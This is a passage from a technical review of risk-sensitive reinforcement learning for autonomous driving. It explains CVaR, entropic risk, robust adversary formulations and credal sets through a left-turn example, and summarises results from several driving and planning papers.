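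In the driving test, the ego vehicle followed a leading car. In the sample drives Greenberg and colleagues show, the policy trained on average reward had an accident, the one trained with the standard CVaR method kept too far back, and CeSoR's policy kept a safe margin. CeSoR's policy stayed only slightly further back than the average-reward policy, which was enough to prevent all accidents, and it used the accelerator and brakes slightly less. The worst outcomes in this test came from simulated traffic, and CeSoR can only oversample conditions that the designer has put into the simulator.

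### Learning the distribution of costs

Another approach, distributional reinforcement learning, keeps every drive and trains a network to predict the distribution of costs that each action might lead to. The network usually describes this distribution by its quantiles. For example, the 90 per cent quantile is the cost that nine out of ten outcomes do not exceed.

Each quantile needs its own training loss, because an ordinary squared error would make the network predict the average. With y the observed cost, q the prediction and t the quantile's level, the quantile loss is

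$$\rho_t(y - q) = (y-q)\,\big(t - \mathbf{1}[\,y < q\,]\big)$$

where the bracketed term equals 1 if the observed cost is below the prediction and 0 otherwise. At t = 0.9, an underestimate costs nine times as much as an equally large overestimate, so the prediction settles where nine costs out of ten fall below it. The average of the quantiles in the worst fraction α then approximates CVaR.

Kamran, Engelgeh and colleagues (2021), in *Minimizing Safety Interference for Safe and Comfortable Automated Driving*, used a network that takes the quantile's level as an input, so the vehicle can adjust its caution while driving, without retraining. In their simulated junctions, parked vehicles hid some of the traffic. A fixed worst-case rule checked every action, assuming for instance that a car was coming at full speed from just beyond the visible area, and replaced any action that failed with an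 emergency manoeuvre. The policy received a reward of 1 for reaching its goal and a penalty each time the rule intervened.

The trained policy crossed 8 seconds faster on average than one trained with DQN, a standard algorithm. Compared with a hand-written policy, it needed 83 per cent fewer interventions but took slightly longer to cross. Kamran and colleagues used a worst-case set to rule out crashes and a risk-sensitive objective for everything else. The policy learned mostly to avoid interventions, which happen often enough in simulation for a network to learn their distribution.

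Crashes are harder to represent in this way. Suppose a network predicts 32 evenly spaced quantiles, each at the middle of its band, so that the highest is at 98.4 per cent. Keeping speed at the left turn has a cost of 0 in 98.9 per cent of encounters, so with exact estimates all 32 quantiles would be 0. The estimated risk of keeping speed would then be 0 at every α, however many crashes the training data contained. A designer would need to place some quantiles much further into the tail, and training them would again depend on very rare drives.

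Enwerem and colleagues apply CVaR only to a separate cost for safety violations. They minimise the average of the ordinary costs plus a multiple of this CVaR, so discomfort and delay don't affect which outcomes count as the worst few per cent. They report that a simulated mobile robot trained this way reached its goal more often and collided less than one trained without the risk term. They didn't test the method on driving.

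### Why the risk of a whole trip does not split into steps

The left turn is a single decision, but a trip contains thousands. The expected cost of a trip is the expected cost of the next step plus the expected cost of the rest, so a policy that minimizes average cost can choose the best action in each situation without remembering how the trip has gone. CVaR lacks this property, and researchers have dealt with the problem in two ways.

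Nested risk applies CVaR afresh at every step, which keeps the step-by-step structure but can greatly exaggerate danger. Suppose a crash with a loss of 1000 happens only if an oncoming car turns late and the road is then slippery, each with a probability of 10 per cent. The crash has a probability of 1 per cent, so the CVaR of the whole trip at α = 10 per cent is 0.01 × 1000 / 0.1 = 100. Under nested risk, the worst 10 per cent of road conditions after a late turn all lead to a crash, so the late turn is assigned a loss of 1000. The worst 10 per cent of first steps are all late turns, so the total is also 1000, as if the crash were certain. A robust Markov decision process can exaggerate danger in the same way when its adversary gets a fresh budget at each step.

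Muni and colleagues prefer the CVaR of the whole trip, which they call static. Choosing the best action then requires remembering earlier costs. In the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula, η works like a budget for the trip, and the second term counts only the cost above it. Each action's expected excess therefore depends on how much of the budget is left when the ego vehicle reaches the junction, which is the last event of the trip in the next table.

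| Budget left | Keep speed | Ease off | Stop | Least overspending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 10.4 | Keep speed |
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 9.4 | Ease off |
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.0 | 0.4 | Stop |

A car with a large budget left stops, because the delay adds no penalty, while a car that has used up its budget through earlier delays minimises its average cost and keeps its speed. This behaviour is correct for an objective that covers the whole trip, but it means that two cars in identical traffic behave differently and the one running late takes the greater risk. A passenger might accept that risk to save time, but an oncoming driver has no reason to.

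### Spreading the penalty over the trip

Bäuerle and Ott had already shown in 2011 that adding the remaining budget to the state gives a policy all the memory it needs to be optimal. Muni and colleagues describe two practical problems with the 2011 method. It penalizes the policy only at the end of the trip, so a learner gets no signal about which actions made it exceed the budget. If the task has no fixed end, the penalty never arrives. Each update then only copies a discounted version of the next state's value, and a learner restricted to bounded estimates converges to a value of zero for every state.

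Their remedy charges each step for the overspending that it adds. If b is the budget left and c is the cost of the step, the charge is

$$\tilde{c}(b, c) = (c-b)_+ - (-b)_+$$

and the budget then falls to b − c. (With a discount factor γ, it becomes (b − c)/γ.) Suppose a trip starts with a budget of 10 and has three delays that cost 4, 8 and 3. The first leaves 6, so it incurs no charge. The second takes the budget to −2 and is charged 2. The budget is already gone when the third arrives, so it is charged its full cost of 3. The charges add up to 5, which is exactly how far the total cost of 15 exceeds the budget.

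The charges add up to the same total, so the best policy stays the same, but the learner now gets its signal at the step that caused the overspending. Muni and colleagues prove that repeated updates then converge to the correct values from any bounded starting point. Because the effect of a cost on any budget is known, the learner can also update its estimates for every possible budget after each simulated step. One training run therefore covers every level α, and choosing a level only means choosing the starting budget.

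The method rounds the budget, which is continuous, to a grid. The error in CVaR is guaranteed to be at most γ/((1 − γ)α) times the grid spacing. At γ = 0.99 and α = 1 per cent, this bound is 9,900 times the spacing, so the guarantee is weak at the levels that matter most for safety unless the grid is extremely fine.

A simulated robot had to cross a small map, with a penalty of 1 for each move and 10 for entering a crater, and it sometimes moved in the wrong direction. With a grid of 5,000 budgets, the policies entered fewer craters as α fell from 100 to 1 per cent, and at low α they had a better CVaR than the policy trained on average return. The robot switched to a longer, safer route when α was between 50 and 60 per cent. Muni and colleagues used tables, not neural networks, and left larger problems to future work, so the method hasn't yet been shown to work for driving.

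Most driving research avoids the problem by predicting the distribution of future costs and choosing the action with the best CVaR at each step. According to Muni and colleagues, Lim and Malik showed in 2022 that such methods optimise neither whole-trip risk nor nested risk. The resulting policies may still drive well, but α is no longer the share of trips on which they were trained to perform best.

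### Disagreement between networks

In an early driving study, *Risk Averse Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, Pan, Seita and colleagues (2019) trained a network with ten output heads, each of which learned from a different sample of the data and predicted the return of every action. They measured risk by the variance between the ten predictions rather than by the tail of the outcomes. The driving policy subtracted 0.1 times this variance from an action's predicted return, and the adversary added the same amount, so it sought out situations in which the predictions disagreed.

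The car drove round a speedway in TORCS, a racing simulator, using camera images. After every ten steps, the adversary took over the car's controls for one step. Pan and colleagues introduced the adversary only after 550,000 training steps, because a policy trained against it from the start earned no reward. Driving forward earned small rewards, and getting stuck or damaged had a penalty of 2.5. The table gives the average penalty per drive, based on each method's best results.

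| Training method | No interference | Random interference | Trained adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.80 | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| Ten heads | 0.90 | 1.1 | 2.5 |
| Ten heads, random interference | 0.10 | 1.0 | 2.1 |
| Ten heads, random interference, variance term | 0.09 | 0.4 | 2.0 |
| Ten heads, adversary | 0.30 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Ten heads, adversary, variance term | 0.08 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Adding the variance term to adversarial training cut the penalty under attack from 1.0 to 0.1, but adding it to training with random interference made almost no difference under attack. The term seems to have helped mainly by producing a better adversary. In tests, the policy chose actions by the average prediction of the ten heads and did not use the variance.

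The risk in this study came from disagreement between models, which differs from the risk of rare, severe outcomes. With enough data, all ten heads would learn that keeping speed at the left turn has an average cost of 1.5, so their variance would be zero and the ego vehicle would keep its speed. Disagreement helps identify situations that a policy has rarely met, but it disappears as the policy gains experience, even though the head-on car remains just as dangerous.

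### Tail risk in simulated junctions

*A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework* (Li, Yu and colleagues, September 2026) combines a CVaR objective with a safety filter. Five networks each predict 32 quantiles of the return, and the policy maximises the CVaR over the worst 25 per cent of outcomes, averaged across the networks. The filter then corrects any action that would bring the car too close to another vehicle or the edge of the road. Its strictness depends on an uncertainty score, which combines how much the networks disagree about the worst outcomes with how widely those outcomes are spread. The filter relaxes when the score is normal and tightens sharply when it is among the highest few per cent.

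The system, RUDC, was trained at a simulated junction without signals and tested on a left turn in denser traffic than in training. A violation is a collision or a breach of traffic rules, and a frozen drive is one that ran out of time.

| Method | Completed | Violations | Frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 61.3% | 35.3% | 3.3% |
| SAC with learned quantiles | 71.3% | 21.6% | 7.1% |
| USL, the strongest earlier method | 81.6% | 16.5% | 1.9% |
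| RUDC without the filter | 83.3% | 15.5% | 1.2% |
| RUDC with a filter of fixed strictness | 8.5% | 3.4% | 88.1% |
| RUDC | 86.3% | 7.9% | 5.8% |

The filter roughly halved violations, but only when its strictness could vary. With a fixed filter, the car hardly ever crossed. RUDC was also safer partly because it drove more slowly, averaging 6.7 metres per second compared with 8.7 for SAC.

The comparison that comes closest to isolating the effect of the tail objective is between RUDC without its filter and a plain ensemble of SAC networks. In ordinary traffic, the violation rate was 10.1 per cent for RUDC and 15.2 per cent for the ensemble. The difference was larger in dense traffic, but the ensemble's reported percentages there add up to 106, so the result for ordinary traffic is more reliable. The ensemble also appears to lack the quantile predictions, so the improvement may not be due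 to CVaR alone.

Li and colleagues varied α from 10 to 100 per cent. Very low values made the policy treat normal situations as hazardous and freeze, while 100 per cent, which gives the tail no extra weight, led to more violations. They chose 25 per cent as a compromise. In the left-turn example, the policy similarly chooses "ease off" at 25 per cent and "stop" at 5 per cent, though it stops because of one extreme crash.

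All of the risk in training came from simulated cars, which followed a version of the Intelligent Driver Model that looks two seconds ahead and yields according to priority. The worst quarter of outcomes therefore contained crashes with rule-following drivers in a busy junction. Such failures were common, and the SAC policy committed violations in more than a third of its drives. Success on them does not show that the same method would detect an event that happens once in a million encounters. Li and colleagues do illustrate one unfamiliar scene, in which three crashed vehicles block the junction. The uncertainty score rose, the filter intervened more, and the car drove slowly past.

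### Ranking planned paths by their worst futures

Many current systems generate a set of possible paths for the ego vehicle and then choose one, and a designer can apply CVaR to that choice alone. *RiSE-Drive* (Zhao, Duan and colleagues, 2026) does this with an existing planner, DrivoR. It keeps DrivoR's cameras, perception networks and generator of 64 candidate paths, and replaces the part that scores the paths.

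For each scene, the new scorer produces four internal codes, each meant to represent a different way in which the future could unfold. It estimates how well every path would turn out under each of the four, then summarises the results as ten quantiles. The score of a path is

$$\text{score} = \text{mean} - 0.5\,(\text{mean} - \mathrm{CVaR}_{20\%}) - 0.1\,\sigma$$

where higher outcomes are better, CVaR is the average of the two lowest quantiles and σ is the standard deviation across the four futures. The mean and the tail therefore have equal weight, with a small deduction for paths whose outcome varies.

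The main tests used NAVSIM, which scores planned paths for safety, progress and comfort in scenes from real driving logs. In its first version, the other vehicles do not react to the ego vehicle. The hard test of the second version adds generated camera views to check whether the planner still performs well after drifting from the recorded path. Both tests have a maximum score of 100. Zhao and colleagues started from a simplified scorer and added their components one group at a time.

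| Scorer | NAVSIM, first version | NAVSIM, second version, hard scenes |
|---|---|---|
| DrivoR's own | 93.1 | 48.3 |
| Simplified | 91.9 | 45.6 |
| Adds the four futures and estimates along each path | 93.5 | 49.2 |
| Adds quantiles | 93.9 | 50.6 |
| Adds ranking by tail risk | 94.2 | 51.3 |

Ranking by tail risk adds 0.3 points in one test and 0.7 in the other, about an eighth of the total gain over the simplified scorer. Most of the gain comes from predicting several futures. In the first test, the complete system avoided at-fault collisions in 99.5 per cent of scenes, compared with 98.9 per cent for DrivoR, but made slightly less progress.

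In HUGSIM, a simulator that reconstructs real streets and lets the planner's actions change what it sees next, the average driving score rose from 35.7 to 39.5. The gain was largest in the scenes rated extreme, where the score rose from 32.5 to 39.2. In the easy scenes, the car completed 76.5 per cent of its route, compared with 80.9 per cent with DrivoR.

The scenes come from real roads, but the tail consists of the worst results among four futures that the network has learned to predict. Training requires a correct outcome for every path under each of these futures, and Zhao and colleagues assume that such targets exist without explaining how they obtained them. Nothing in the scorer ties the four futures to how often events happen on the road. If one of them were a late turn at the junction, it would count in the ranking as roughly one possibility in four, and if none of them were, it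 would not affect the ranking.

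## Where the alternatives are mathematically the same

For a single decision, CVaR training gives the same value as a zero-sum game against an adversary with limited powers, even though it has no explicit opponent. KL sets and most of the other alternatives are also equivalent to games of this kind, but models of drivers with their own aims are not.

### CVaR as a limited adversary

Suppose an adversary can change how often each behaviour occurs but cannot multiply any learned probability by more than 1/α. If Q(b) is the probability it gives to behaviour b, the rule is

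$$Q(b) \le \frac{P_0(b)}{\alpha} \ \text{ for every } b, \qquad \sum_b Q(b) = 1$$

The dual form of CVaR states that the highest average cost this adversary can cause is exactly CVaR<sub>α</sub>(C). To prove it, first show that the adversary can't do better than CVaR. For any number η and any permitted Q,

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[C] = \eta + \mathbb{E}_Q[C-\eta] \le \eta + \mathbb{E}_Q\big[(C-\eta)_+\big] \le \eta + \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}_{P_0}\big[(C-\eta)_+\big]$$

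The first inequality replaces every negative value of C − η with zero, which cannot lower the average. The second replaces each Q(b) with the largest value the rule allows. The right-hand side is the Rockafellar–Uryasev expression, whose minimum over η is the CVaR. The bound holds for every η, so it holds at that minimum.

The adversary can reach the bound with a permitted Q. It raises the probability of the highest-cost behaviour to its cap, then that of the next highest, and stops when the probabilities add up to 1. Let η be the cost of the behaviour at which it stops. Behaviours with cost below η have zero probability, so the first inequality becomes an equality. Behaviours with cost above η are at their caps, so the second does too.

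The next table applies this to easing off at the left turn, with α at 10 per cent.

| Other car | Learned probability | Cap (ten times as much) | Adversary's choice | Cost of easing off | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comes head-on | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1000 | 10.00 |
| Turns late | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 2 | 0.20 |
| Waits | 0.989 | no effect | 0.89 | 1 | 0.89 |

The contributions add up to 11.09, which matches the CVaR computed by averaging over the worst tenth of encounters. The adversary can also use these probabilities against the other two actions, because the head-on car is always the costliest behaviour and a late turn never costs less than waiting. At this junction, training on the 10 per cent CVaR is therefore the same as ordinary average-cost training in a simulator where 10 per cent of cars turn late and 1 per cent come head-on. In most problems, the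 costliest behaviour depends on what the ego vehicle does, so no single simulator would be enough.

### Three routes to the entropic risk

The cost left after the KL-penalised adversary's payment, τ ln E[exp(C/τ)], is called the entropic risk. A quantal-response attacker that starts from the learned probabilities gives the same value, and a short calculation connects all three. Let P\* be the attacker's distribution, P<sub>0</sub>(b) exp(C(b)/τ)/Z. For any other distribution P, write P/P<sub>0</sub> as (P/P\*) × (P\*/P<sub>0</sub>) inside the KL divergence. Then

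$$\mathbb{E}_P[C] - \tau D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, P_0) = \tau \ln Z - \tau D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, P^*)$$

The left side is the KL-penalised adversary's objective, and τ ln Z is the entropic risk. KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same. The objective's maximum is therefore the entropic risk, and the adversary reaches it only by using the quantal-response attacker's distribution.

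If the ego vehicle keeps its speed and τ is 500, the attacker raises the average cost from 1.5 to 7.9. Subtracting the attacker's penalty of 4.2 for departing from the learned model gives 3.7, which is the entropic risk. The three approaches agree only after this subtraction. ADV-0 omits the penalty from the ego vehicle's reward, which should do little harm because the penalty doesn't depend on how the ego vehicle drives as long as the attacker's distribution over paths stays fixed.

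The starting distribution matters much more. Reddi and colleagues reward their adversary for randomness, which is equivalent to penalizing it for departing from a uniform distribution. At τ = 1000, keeping speed has an entropic risk of 2.2 if the attacker starts from the learned probabilities and about 464 if it starts from three equally likely behaviours. Similarly, the worst-k average of Dong and colleagues over n adversaries is the CVaR at level k/n when all n are treated as equally likely.

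### Coherent risk measures

These identities are cases of a more general result. In 1999 Artzner, Delbaen, Eber and Heath proposed four properties that a sensible measure of risk should have and called measures with all four coherent. In terms of costs, the properties are:

- A plan that costs at least as much as another in every outcome is at least as risky.
- Adding a fixed amount to the cost of every outcome adds that amount to the risk.
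- Doubling every cost doubles the risk, and likewise for any other positive factor.
- The risk of two costs together is no more than the sum of their separate risks.

When there are finitely many outcomes, a risk measure is coherent exactly when it equals the highest average cost over some set of probability distributions. It is easy to check that the highest average over a set is coherent. For example, the risk of two costs combined is at most the sum of their separate risks, because the adversary must choose one distribution for the combined cost but could choose a different one for each cost separately. The converse needs convex duality. The set consists of every distribution whose average cost never exceeds the risk, whatever the cost, and the hard part is showing that for each cost, the average under one of these distributions equals the risk.

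VaR is not subadditive, meaning that the VaR of a total cost can exceed the sum of the VaRs of its parts. Suppose a trip passes two junctions, each with an independent 0.8 per cent chance of a crash that costs 1000. At a level of 1 per cent, each junction has a VaR of 0. The chance of at least one crash is about 1.6 per cent, so the trip has a VaR of 1000. VaR therefore cannot be written as the worst-case expected cost over any set of traffic models.

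Entropic risk lacks the third property. At τ = 500, doubling every cost at the left turn raises the entropic risk of keeping speed from 3.7 to about 27. Entropic risk is one of the convex risk measures, which *Soft Robust MDPs and Risk-Sensitive MDPs* (Zhang, Hu and Li, 2023) describes as the worst case, over probability distributions, of the average cost minus a penalty that depends on the distribution. The paper's own theorem extends this to sequences of decisions. A policy that is optimal under such a measure at every step is also optimal against an adversary that incurs the matching penalty at every step.

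A KL budget gives a coherent risk measure called entropic value at risk (EVaR). *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (Hau, Delage and colleagues, 2023) writes EVaR at level α as the worst average over distributions within a KL divergence of ln(1/α) from the nominal one, a budget of about 2.3 for α = 10 per cent. The next table treats each objective as a limit on one adversary and shows how often that adversary produces each hazard if the ego vehicle keeps its speed.

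| Objective | What the adversary may do | Head-on cars | Late turns | Ego vehicle's best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average cost | Nothing | 0.1% | 1% | Keep speed |
| Takeover, ε = 0.02 | Choose freely in 2% of encounters | 2.1% | 1.0% | Stop |
| CVaR, α = 10% | Multiply any probability by up to 10 | 1% | 10% | Ease off |
| KL penalty, τ = 200 | Depart from the model for a price | 12.9% | 1.1% | Stop |
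| EVaR, α = 10% | Depart by a KL divergence of up to 2.3 | 43% | 0.8% | Stop |
| Minimax | Anything | 100% | 0% | Stop |

Every row of the table is a zero-sum game in which the adversary tries to raise the ego vehicle's cost, and the rows differ only in how they restrict the adversary. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) also treats robust decision problems as a type of two-player game. So we can't prefer CVaR or a KL set to adversarial training on the grounds that drivers are not hostile. The better reason is that the restriction keeps the adversary's traffic closer to real traffic, but restrictions differ greatly. At the same nominal level of 10 per cent, CVaR allows head-on cars in 1 per cent of encounters and EVaR in 43 per cent.

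Some newer objectives are also equivalent to worst-case ones. Apart from a small deduction for spread, RiSE-Drive's score equals the lowest average score an adversary could produce by multiplying the probability of each predicted outcome by a factor between 0.5 and 3.

### Limits at each step and limits over the whole trip

The single left turn doesn't show a difference that appears when a trip has several steps. In *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making*, Chow, Tamar and colleagues (2015) derived the adversary that matches the CVaR of a whole trip. This adversary may multiply the probability of each next state by a factor, but the product of the factors along any trip must not exceed 1/α. If it uses most of this budget at one junction, it has little left for the next.

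Nested CVaR gives the adversary a new budget at every step, which is why it treated the crash after a late turn on a slippery road as certain. With one budget for the whole trip and α = 10 per cent, the adversary can make that crash at most ten times as likely.

The factors in Chow and colleagues' proposition depend only on the current and previous states, which is not quite enough to match the CVaR. Suppose a trip has three junctions, each with an even chance of a delay that costs 1. The worst half of trips have at least two delays and an average cost of 2.25. To produce only those trips, the adversary must leave the odds at the third junction unchanged if both earlier ones caused delays, but force a delay there if only the second did. An adversary that knows only whether the second junction caused a delay cannot tell these cases apart. The equality holds if the state also records the cost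 so far, which the policy of Muni and colleagues also needs.

Penalizing KL divergence avoids the problem, because the divergence of a whole trip is the sum of the average divergences at its steps. In the slippery-road example at τ = 500, the entropic risk is about 31 whether the designer applies the formula once to the whole trip or separately at each step. With a discount factor, the two calculations agree only if the penalty weight rises over time.

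Limits at each step lead to a well-defined game. *Markov Decision Processes with Recursive Risk Measures* (2020) shows that applying a coherent risk measure at every step is equivalent to playing against "nature", an imaginary opponent that picks the worst permitted distribution after seeing the action. *Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes and their Connection to Risk Measures* (Bäuerle and Glauner, 2020) identifies cases in which such a game is the same as minimising one coherent risk measure of the total cost. That measure need not be the one applied at each step, so a policy trained with nested CVaR generally does not minimise the CVaR of the trip's total cost.

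### A step-by-step method that fails

Chow and colleagues also tried to optimize the CVaR of a whole trip one step at a time. They let the level α change during the trip. If the adversary multiplies the probability of the next state by ξ, the level in that state becomes αξ. For a fixed policy, this method gives the correct CVaR. They then let the policy choose the best action for each combination of state and level, and claimed that the result was optimal for every α at once.

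Hau and colleagues disproved this with a small example that uses rewards instead of costs. A trip starts in state A or state B with equal probability. The reward in B is always 10. In A the policy can accept 0 or gamble, with a 60 per cent chance of 100 and a 40 per cent chance of −50. The level α is 50 per cent. If the policy accepts 0, the worst half of trips are those that start in A, so the CVaR is 0. If it gambles, the worst half is made up of the 20 per cent of all trips that end at −50 and 30 per cent that end at 10, so the CVaR is −14. The best possible CVaR is therefore 0, but the method of Chow and colleagues gives 4.

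The error arises because the method lets the policy choose its action in A after seeing the level there, which depends on how much probability the adversary has moved to A. If the adversary moves everything to A, the level is 100 per cent, and the policy gambles because the gamble's plain average is 40. If the adversary puts less than 60 per cent on A, the policy accepts 0. The adversary does best at exactly 60 per cent, where the value is 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4. On a real trip there is no adversary to observe, so the policy has to commit to one action in A, and the CVaR measures the worst case for that action. At 60 per cent the method also rates the two actions as equal, so it could return the gamble, whose true CVaR is −14.

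Chow and colleagues make this change of order in the last step of the induction proof in their appendix. Hau and colleagues show that a finer grid of levels does not remove the error. The method can err only by making the worst outcomes look better than they are, which is the dangerous direction for a safety measure. Hau and colleagues list a motion planner for automated vehicles among the affected applications.

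Godbout and Durand (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, trace the failure to conflicts between the levels that the method assigns along a trip. They also give an example in which no single policy over states and levels is optimal for every starting level. They recommend training for the specific level the designer wants. The dual form itself is unaffected, and so are methods that keep a running total of the cost, including that of Muni and colleagues, because those methods never use the adversary's probabilities to choose an action.

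The experiment in the 2015 paper is still some evidence that risk-averse policies tolerate modelling errors. A simulated vehicle had to cross a grid of 3,312 cells with 80 obstacles. Chow and colleagues trained one policy on average cost and one on CVaR at 11 per cent, then tested both on 20 maps in which each obstacle had an even chance of moving by one cell. The average-cost policy failed in more than 120 of 400 runs and the CVaR policy in 5, though the CVaR policy took slightly longer routes (an average cost of 18.9 instead of 18.1 on successful runs). The dual form does not guarantee this result, because the original map gave no probability to an obstacle in its new cell. The CVaR policy probably did better because it kept a wider margin from obstacles.

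### Drivers with aims of their own

The equivalence fails when the other driver's choices depend on that driver's own costs. At a temperature of 10, the noisy driver at the left turn comes late in 0.74 per cent of encounters and almost never head-on, so the ego vehicle's average cost of keeping speed is about 0.37. The average is 1.5 under the learned probabilities, so the worst case over any set that includes the learned model is at least 1.5 and cannot be as low as 0.37.

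General-sum games can also break the first property of a coherent risk measure, that higher costs never mean lower risk. In the game with costs for both drivers, one equilibrium has the ego vehicle easing off while the other car turns, at a cost of 2 to the ego vehicle. Suppose the ego vehicle carries a load that makes any slowing cost 60. It will then keep its speed whatever the other driver does. If the other driver knows this, they will wait, because waiting costs them 1 and turning costs them 50. The ego vehicle's cost then falls to 0. Its higher cost of slowing has made it better off by changing the other driver's decision. An adversary that tries to maximize the ego vehicle's cost would never respond that way.

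The objection that a zero-sum adversary never makes room therefore applies to CVaR and KL sets too, except to the extent that the nominal model P<sub>0</sub> already includes cooperation. Designers can still use a model of self-interested drivers as P<sub>0</sub> and apply CVaR to the costs it predicts.

### Justifying the parameter

The equivalence of the formulas doesn't settle which value of α, τ or δ a regulator or an engineer should accept. In banking regulation, where Godbout and Durand describe CVaR as a gold standard, the Basel Committee's market-risk rules set the level at 2.5 per cent. A bank has about 250 trading days a year, so its worst 2.5 per cent are about six days, and it sees new ones every year. At the left turn, the same level would make the ego vehicle stop or keep its speed, depending on how rare the hazards are.

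The dual form shows that setting α to 10 per cent also protects against a model that underestimates the rate of any behaviour by up to a factor of ten. Engineers can use data on how often cars turn late to check whether the model's errors stay within that factor. A KL budget is harder to justify this way because the factor it allows depends on how rare the behaviour is. The parameter τ has no meaning until the scale of the costs is fixed.

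One value of α cannot serve both purposes, though. Suppose a regulator wants a low average cost over the worst 10 per cent of real encounters, and the engineer admits that the true probabilities could be up to k times the learned ones. CVaR multiplies the true probabilities by up to a further 1/α, so the worst case over both is exactly the CVaR at level α/k under the learned model. If k is 2, the engineer must train at 5 per cent, and the ego vehicle stops instead of easing off. Easing off remains the best choice only if k is at most about 1.4.

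Like a KL set, CVaR gives no protection at any level against a behaviour that the learned model rules out.

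## Whether rare hazards can be learned from driving data

CVaR and KL sets only multiply the probabilities in the learned traffic model P<sub>0</sub>, so a behaviour with probability zero stays at zero whatever α, δ or τ the designer chooses. ADV-0's theorem has the same limitation because it assumes that real traffic is close to its forecasting network's predictions.

### A log that contains only waiting cars

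Suppose a designer estimates the traffic at the left turn from 60 recorded encounters, and the oncoming car waited in all of them. At the original rates, about half of all samples of 60 encounters would contain only waiting cars. The estimated model gives waiting a probability of 1, so the costs are 0 for keeping speed, 1 for easing off and 10 for stopping. These costs are the same at every CVaR level and every KL budget, so the ego vehicle will keep its speed unless a new log contains an encounter in which the oncoming car did not wait.

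A total variation set can include the behaviour missing from the data, because it limits how much probability the adversary can move rather than the ratio of new probability to old. The next table gives the worst-case average costs when the adversary can move up to 5 per cent of the probability.

| Set around the log of waiting cars | Keep speed | Ease off | Stop | Lowest cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
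| Any CVaR level or KL budget | 0 | 1 | 10 | Keep speed |
| Total variation 0.05, late turns allowed | 2.5 | 1.05 | 10 | Ease off |
| Total variation 0.05, late turns and head-on cars allowed | 50 | 50.95 | 29.5 | Stop |

With a total variation set, the designer still has to put the late turn on the list of behaviours, perhaps after watching other junctions or reading crash reports, and must again decide whether to include the head-on car.

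### What an absence of events can show

The log does limit how common an unseen behaviour can be. If a behaviour has probability p in each encounter, the chance of never seeing it in n independent encounters is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. Setting this to 5 per cent gives the largest p that the log leaves plausible at 95 per cent confidence:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. For 60 encounters the bound is about 5 per cent, so the driving data roughly justify the radius of 0.05 in the table.

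The bound also shows how long the policy should stay cautious. If the designer allows for only late turns and minimises the worst-case average cost, easing off stays best until the bound falls below about 2 per cent, which takes about 145 encounters without a late turn. With the 10 per cent CVaR instead, easing off stays best for about 1,470 such encounters. At the assumed rate of one in a hundred, a late turn would almost certainly have appeared by then, and the designer could estimate its rate directly.

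Rarer events require very long driving distances. Xu, Lin and colleagues searched 6.4 million miles of Waymo logs, and an event that never occurred in that distance could still happen as often as once every 2.1 million miles. To show that a vehicle has no more than one fatal crash per 100 million miles, a company would have to drive about 300 million miles without a fatal crash. The rule also assumes that every encounter carries the same risk, so sixty encounters at a junction on dry afternoons provide little evidence about the risk there on a wet night.

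KL divergence can produce the same bound if the designer reverses its two arguments. D<sub>KL</sub>(P<sub>0</sub>‖P) averages over logged behaviours, so an unrecorded behaviour adds no term and the set can include it. For a log of n waiting cars, this divergence is −ln P(wait), and limiting it to (ln 20)/n gives exactly the formula above. The earlier KL sets used D<sub>KL</sub>(P‖P<sub>0</sub>), which is infinite when P gives an unrecorded behaviour positive probability.

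### An agent that drives into an unrecorded hazard

*Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues, 2026) uses the reversed divergence. It builds a credal set, which is a set of probability distributions that are plausible given the evidence, and this set shrinks as data accumulate.

One test used a small driving task in which a simulated car crosses a grid to reach a goal. Reaching the goal adds 40 to the reward, each step subtracts 1, and a crash subtracts 8 and ends the drive. The direct road takes 8 steps and passes through three hazard cells, each with a 10 per cent chance of a crash, so about 27 per cent of drives crash. Its average reward is still 20.4, higher than the 14 that a safe detour of 26 steps always earns.

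The car plans from a fixed log that contains 1,000 observations of each ordinary cell but only 1 to 50 of each hazard cell. A hazard cell often has no recorded crash, so the point estimate of its crash probability is zero.

| Observations of a hazard cell | Chance that none is a crash | Point estimate if none is | Upper limit of the credal set if none is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 0% | 85% |
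| 8 | 43% | 0% | 21% |
| 20 | 12% | 0% | 9% |

Löhr and colleagues use a looser cut-off than the 3/n rule, so their upper limits are lower, at about 1.9/n.

One agent maximised the expected reward under the point estimates. It kept driving into the hazard and crashed in about 27 per cent of drives. The second minimised the CVaR over the worst 10 per cent of outcomes under the same estimates. It also drove into the hazard while the log contained no crashes there, because the estimated model then had no bad outcomes to average. It took the detour only once the log contained evidence of the danger. The third minimised the CVaR under the worst crash probabilities in the credal sets. It never crashed, however few observations it had, but taking the detour lowered its average reward.

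The last two agents differ only in the credal set, so the result isolates its effect. But the designers had already specified, for the third agent, that a crash was possible in every cell and how large the penalty would be. Credal sets therefore protect against events whose probability is unknown, but not against a kind of event that nobody has listed.

The task also suited the method because the dangerous cells were the ones with few observations. A safe road that the car had rarely visited would have looked just as dangerous. The detour looked safe only because each of its 25 cells had 1,000 observations, which kept the worst-case probability of a crash along it to 4.6 per cent. With 100 observations per cell, that probability would have been about 38 per cent. A car that used the method on every unfamiliar street might reject every route.

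Löhr and colleagues found the same pattern in a simulated hospital triage. They varied the number of training patients from an unusual group with sepsis from 0 to 120. A method that trained on the worst losses avoided sending such patients home when the data contained some of them, but did as badly as ordinary training when it contained none. The credal method's CVaR stayed between 6.4 and 6.9 across the whole range.

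### How well models of driving fit the tail

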